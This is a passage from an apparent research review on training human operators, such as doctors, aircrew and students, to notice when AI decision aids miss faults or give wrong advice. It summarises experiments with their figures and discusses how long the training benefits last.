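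The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid then failed to announce two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenters gave feedback to make sure they knew. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly throughout practice. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly, then missed one, missed another a little later, and gave a wrong diagnosis at the end.

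| | Students who only received the warning | Students who also experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings looked up per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Most students who had only been warned were unprepared for the first missed fault. Experiencing two failures in practice made a large difference, although each group had only about a dozen students. By the second missed fault the groups were almost equal, presumably because the first had taught the students who had only been warned the same lesson. So the training mainly let students learn this lesson in practice rather than on the job, which is well worthwhile if the first failure on the job could kill someone.

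The training did not help students detect wrong diagnoses. Students who had experienced missed faults looked around more while the aid was silent, but once it gave a diagnosis, they checked it no more closely than the others did. Across both groups, students who later followed the wrong diagnosis had been looking up 49% of the readings needed to verify earlier diagnoses, compared with 89% among those who rejected it.

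In an experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that experiencing rare failures of a diagnostic aid during training made people check its advice significantly more, though still not completely. They also describe a 2006 version in which trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid was silent.

Jürgen Sauer, Alain Chavaillaz and David Wastell (2016) compared the two kinds of failure after a longer gap. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours, each with an aid that was fully reliable, sometimes gave a wrong diagnosis, or sometimes missed a fault. A week later, everyone spent three hours with an aid that failed in both ways. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, possibly because every diagnosis they had received in training was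 correct. They may have learned to distrust the aid only when it reported no fault.

Wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults. The three kinds of training also produced different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared during the test session, so trust ratings were again a poor guide to behaviour.

A course on the head-scan aid should therefore include both bleeds that the aid misses and false marks where there is no bleed. Doctors who practise catching only one kind of error could be no better at catching the other, or even get worse at it.

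Showing people many errors can also make them rely less on a useful aid. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports an experiment in which 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that highlighted the words behind its verdict. Some participants first did eight "debugging" exercises. In each, they decided whether the AI's advice was right, corrected any highlighting they thought was misleading, and then saw what they had missed. Participants who did the exercises relied on the AI less but got no better at choosing when to rely on it, which the researchers had expected the exercises to teach.

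The AI was wrong in half of He and colleagues' exercises, which may explain part of the result. People who saw its weaknesses early tended to underestimate it afterwards. AI is usually much better than people at spotting fake reviews, so underestimating it leads to more mistakes. Bahner and colleagues' practice aid failed on only two faults in ten, and their students had already learned to find faults without it. He and colleagues' participants had written guidelines, but little skill of their own to rely on when they rejected the AI's advice.

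Trainees on a short course still need plenty of errors to practise on. It would probably help to tell them how often the aid fails in real use, and to finish with a session in which it fails at that rate.

### Practising the check itself

Suspecting that an aid is wrong helps little if the operator can't judge its output. Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, trained this judgement directly. Forty French military aircrew flew a 15-minute low-level route in a virtual-reality simulator. Every 90 seconds, a simulated drone proposed a target with a picture and a sentence describing the target's position relative to another object. Half of the sentences were wrong, and the crew member had ten seconds to decide whether each one was correct while still flying the aircraft.

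After the first flight, 18 participants spent 45 minutes at an ordinary computer judging 160 more proposals. After each one, they saw whether they had been right, together with a compass that made the positions easier to understand. The other 22 had no extra practice. Everyone flew again the next day.

| | First flight | Next day |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, with practice | 48% | 25% |
| Errors, without practice | 51% | 43% |
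| Response time, with practice | 7.5 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Response time, without practice | 7.9 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

On the first flight, these aircrew's error rate was close to the 50% that guessing would have produced, so their answers carried almost no information about which proposals were right. After practice, they were much better at telling right proposals from wrong ones, and a change in how readily they accepted proposals couldn't alone explain the improvement.

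Hurault and colleagues don't separate wrong acceptances from wrong rejections. If the two were equally likely, the catch rate rose from 52% to 75% and the false override rate fell from 48% to 25%. Accepting a quarter of the wrong targets would still be terrible in combat. But this is some of the best evidence for fast onboarding, because 45 minutes of practice nearly halved the errors and saved time.

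The training and the test used the same type of error, and participants knew that every proposal needed an answer. The experiment can't show whether participants would notice a different kind of mistake, such as a correctly located target that turns out to be a school, or whether they would keep checking if 97% of the proposals were right.

In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) tried to train people to make a habit of gathering enough evidence. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people looking for a hostile ship stopped collecting evidence sooner when they had an aid. This time, participants first had to collect a lot of evidence about the ships' movements and use the aid, and afterwards could choose how much to collect and when to use the aid.

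With that freedom, people collected less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but they performed better than in trials without the aid. Patton and colleagues see this as a promising form of short training. The idea is sensible because people who have seen what thorough checking achieves may be more willing to do it. But the improvement over unaided trials could come from the aid itself as well as the training, and it doesn't necessarily mean a higher catch rate.

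### Teaching people where an aid is weak

General lessons about AI don't teach a doctor which scans to worry about. For *"Hello AI"* (2019), Carrie Cai and colleagues asked 21 pathologists what they would want to know before using an AI aid for diagnosing prostate cancer. Besides reasons for individual outputs, the pathologists wanted to know the aid's known strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had designed it to do best, and its "point of view", such as whether it tended to be strict or lenient in borderline cases. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion.

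Cai and colleagues studied what experts want, so their study doesn't show that having this information would make experts better at catching errors. Mozannar and colleagues drew on that study and tested the question more directly with their onboarding method, which is based on plain-language rules.

1. **Collect decisions.** People do the task without the AI and then with it. For each case, the researchers record what people decided alone, whether they tended to use the AI's answer, what the AI answered and what was correct.
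2. **Find regions.** Software converts every case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers. An algorithm then searches for a cluster, or region, in which people would make fewer errors if they always used the AI, or always ignored it. It rejects regions that are too small or too large, or where the best choice varies too much from case to case.
3. **Describe each region.** A language model reads short descriptions of 15 cases from inside the region and 5 from outside, and writes a summary. The algorithm then looks for cases that don't fit, namely an outside case that closely matches the summary and an inside case that matches it poorly. The language model uses these to write a better summary, and the process repeats.
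4. **Teach the rules.** New users try a case from each region and learn whether they and the AI were right. They then see the rule, more examples, and how well people and the AI do in that region. At the end they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The algorithm ranks regions by their gain:

gain = errors people make with their current habits − errors they would make by following the rule

Suppose a region contains 200 blurred head scans. Doctors misread 40 of them with their current habits and would misread 25 without the aid. The aid alone misreads 70. The rule "ignore the aid on blurred scans" has a gain of 15, and "always use the aid" has a gain of −30. If the aid makes many errors in a region but doctors already ignore it there, the region would have little or no gain, so the course would leave it out.

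The repeated descriptions make the rules more precise. In one example, the region contained pictures of motorways at night without cars. The first summary mentioned the motorway, the night and the weather, but not the lack of cars. After comparing the region with pictures of busy city streets, the language model added that the road was clear and uncongested. This step matters because people are not very good at working out such rules themselves. In an earlier study by the same team, only half of the participants described the regions accurately, and those who did performed significantly better.

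Mozannar and colleagues tested the method with online participants, about 50 in each condition. In one task, participants decided whether a blurred picture of a road contained a traffic light. Everyone first received a card with basic facts about the AI, including that its training pictures came from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that its accuracy was 90% for scenes with more than five traffic lights but 62% for scenes with one to four.

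| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with AI and the card only | 77.2% |
| People with AI, after practice and feedback on regions from another method | 80.4% |
| People with AI, after the full onboarding | 82.6% |

Full onboarding raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points over the card alone, or about one more correct answer in the 20 pictures each participant judged. People and AI together did better than either alone, which is rare in such studies. Onboarding without written rules wasn't significantly better than the card. But the difference between the two kinds of onboarding could easily be due to chance, so the study is weak evidence that the rules add much to practice with feedback.

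The gain may not have come from catching more errors. After onboarding, participants used the AI's answer more often, on 25.5% of pictures compared with 16.5%, so some of the improvement could come from accepting good advice they would otherwise have ignored. Mozannar and colleagues report overall accuracy, but not how often participants caught the AI's errors.

Onboarding made no difference in a second task, where people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older language model. They scored 75.0% with the card alone and 74.4% after onboarding. The AI was 20 percentage points more accurate than people on their own, so people had less to add. It also often expressed uncertainty in its explanations, which may have shown people when to doubt it.

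Displaying the rules during the task instead of teaching them beforehand didn't help either. In the question task, participants who only saw recommendations to use or ignore the AI scored 69.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. Hospitals shouldn't assume that on-screen reminders can replace training.

### Emergencies that trainees don't expect

Airlines have trained people to handle rare failures for decades, and their experience shows how such training can go wrong. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) asked 18 airline pilots to deal with three emergencies in a simulator: an aerodynamic stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. All three are regular parts of pilots' training and tests.

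The pilots responded correctly and much alike when the emergencies came in the usual way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied a great deal when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. They knew the procedures, but in ordinary training pilots also know which emergency is coming, so they get plenty of practice at responding and little at recognising when the response is needed. The 737 MAX crews had to recognise this amid several alarms at once, and their conversion course had left out the system that was failing.

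If the last exercise in a course on a decision aid is always "find the error", trainees will look for one because they know it is there. They may do very well on the exercise and still miss the same error on a busy ward. Instructors could put errors into exercises that seem to be about something else, such as writing reports quickly, and leave some exercises without any.

In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Annemarie Landman and colleagues had two small groups of pilots practise dealing with control problems in a simulator. One group trained on predictable problems, while the other trained on varied problems that came without warning. When both groups later faced a new, unexpected problem, the pilots with unpredictable training coped better.

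This suggests that variety helps people apply what they know to situations they haven't practised. That is encouraging for operators who may meet unfamiliar inputs, since no course can include every kind. But it is uncertain whether unpredictable practice would help a doctor using an aid trained only on adults. A pilot can feel that something is wrong when an aircraft handles badly, while the doctor gets no such signal if the aid's output looks confident and normal.

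### What works, and for how long

Short training can help operators catch ordinary errors. The best evidence supports practice at judging the aid's outputs with immediate feedback, and practice with an aid that fails in each of the ways it might fail at work. A few hours can be enough if trainees already know the job or can learn the relevant part in that time. General lessons about AI have mixed results, and even a long course, such as the 20-hour one, can leave people open to wrong advice.

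Teaching specific rules looks most useful for out-of-distribution inputs, if somebody already knows where the aid is weak. The traffic-light experiment supports this only indirectly, because the rules covered the same kind of pictures participants later judged. Unpredictable practice might help with inputs nobody has foreseen, but the evidence comes from pilots handling aircraft.

There is hardly any evidence that short training helps people detect manipulation. In the closest test, five radiologists studied 100 pairs of genuine and fake mammograms, and only one clearly improved. Training people to respond to a security alarm or work without the aid is more promising, because they can rehearse those procedures.

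Very little is known about how long any of these benefits last. The students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment practised with the aid and took the test on the same day. Hurault and colleagues tested people after 24 hours, and the pupils who had the two-hour lesson on AI took their test after two days. Sauer and colleagues waited a week, and one of the effects they found then was harmful. None of these experiments followed people for a month, let alone through a year of accurate outputs and false alarms.

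Some of the benefits will probably fade as operators see long runs of correct outputs and seldom use the skills they practised. Kluge (2016), in *Cognitive Readiness*, treats refresher training as part of preparing control-room staff for non-routine events. Refreshers for decision aids also seem sensible, and could be held in the same sessions as scheduled practice without the aid. Without retention studies, however, an organisation can only guess whether to hold them monthly or yearly.

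An organisation could find out whether the improvement lasts without much difficulty, by testing a group of operators with seeded errors just after the course, then again after one month and six months. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, with 80% power, requires roughly 80 errors at each test, or four for each of 20 operators. Some operators would need to skip the one-month test, because taking it would refresh their training.
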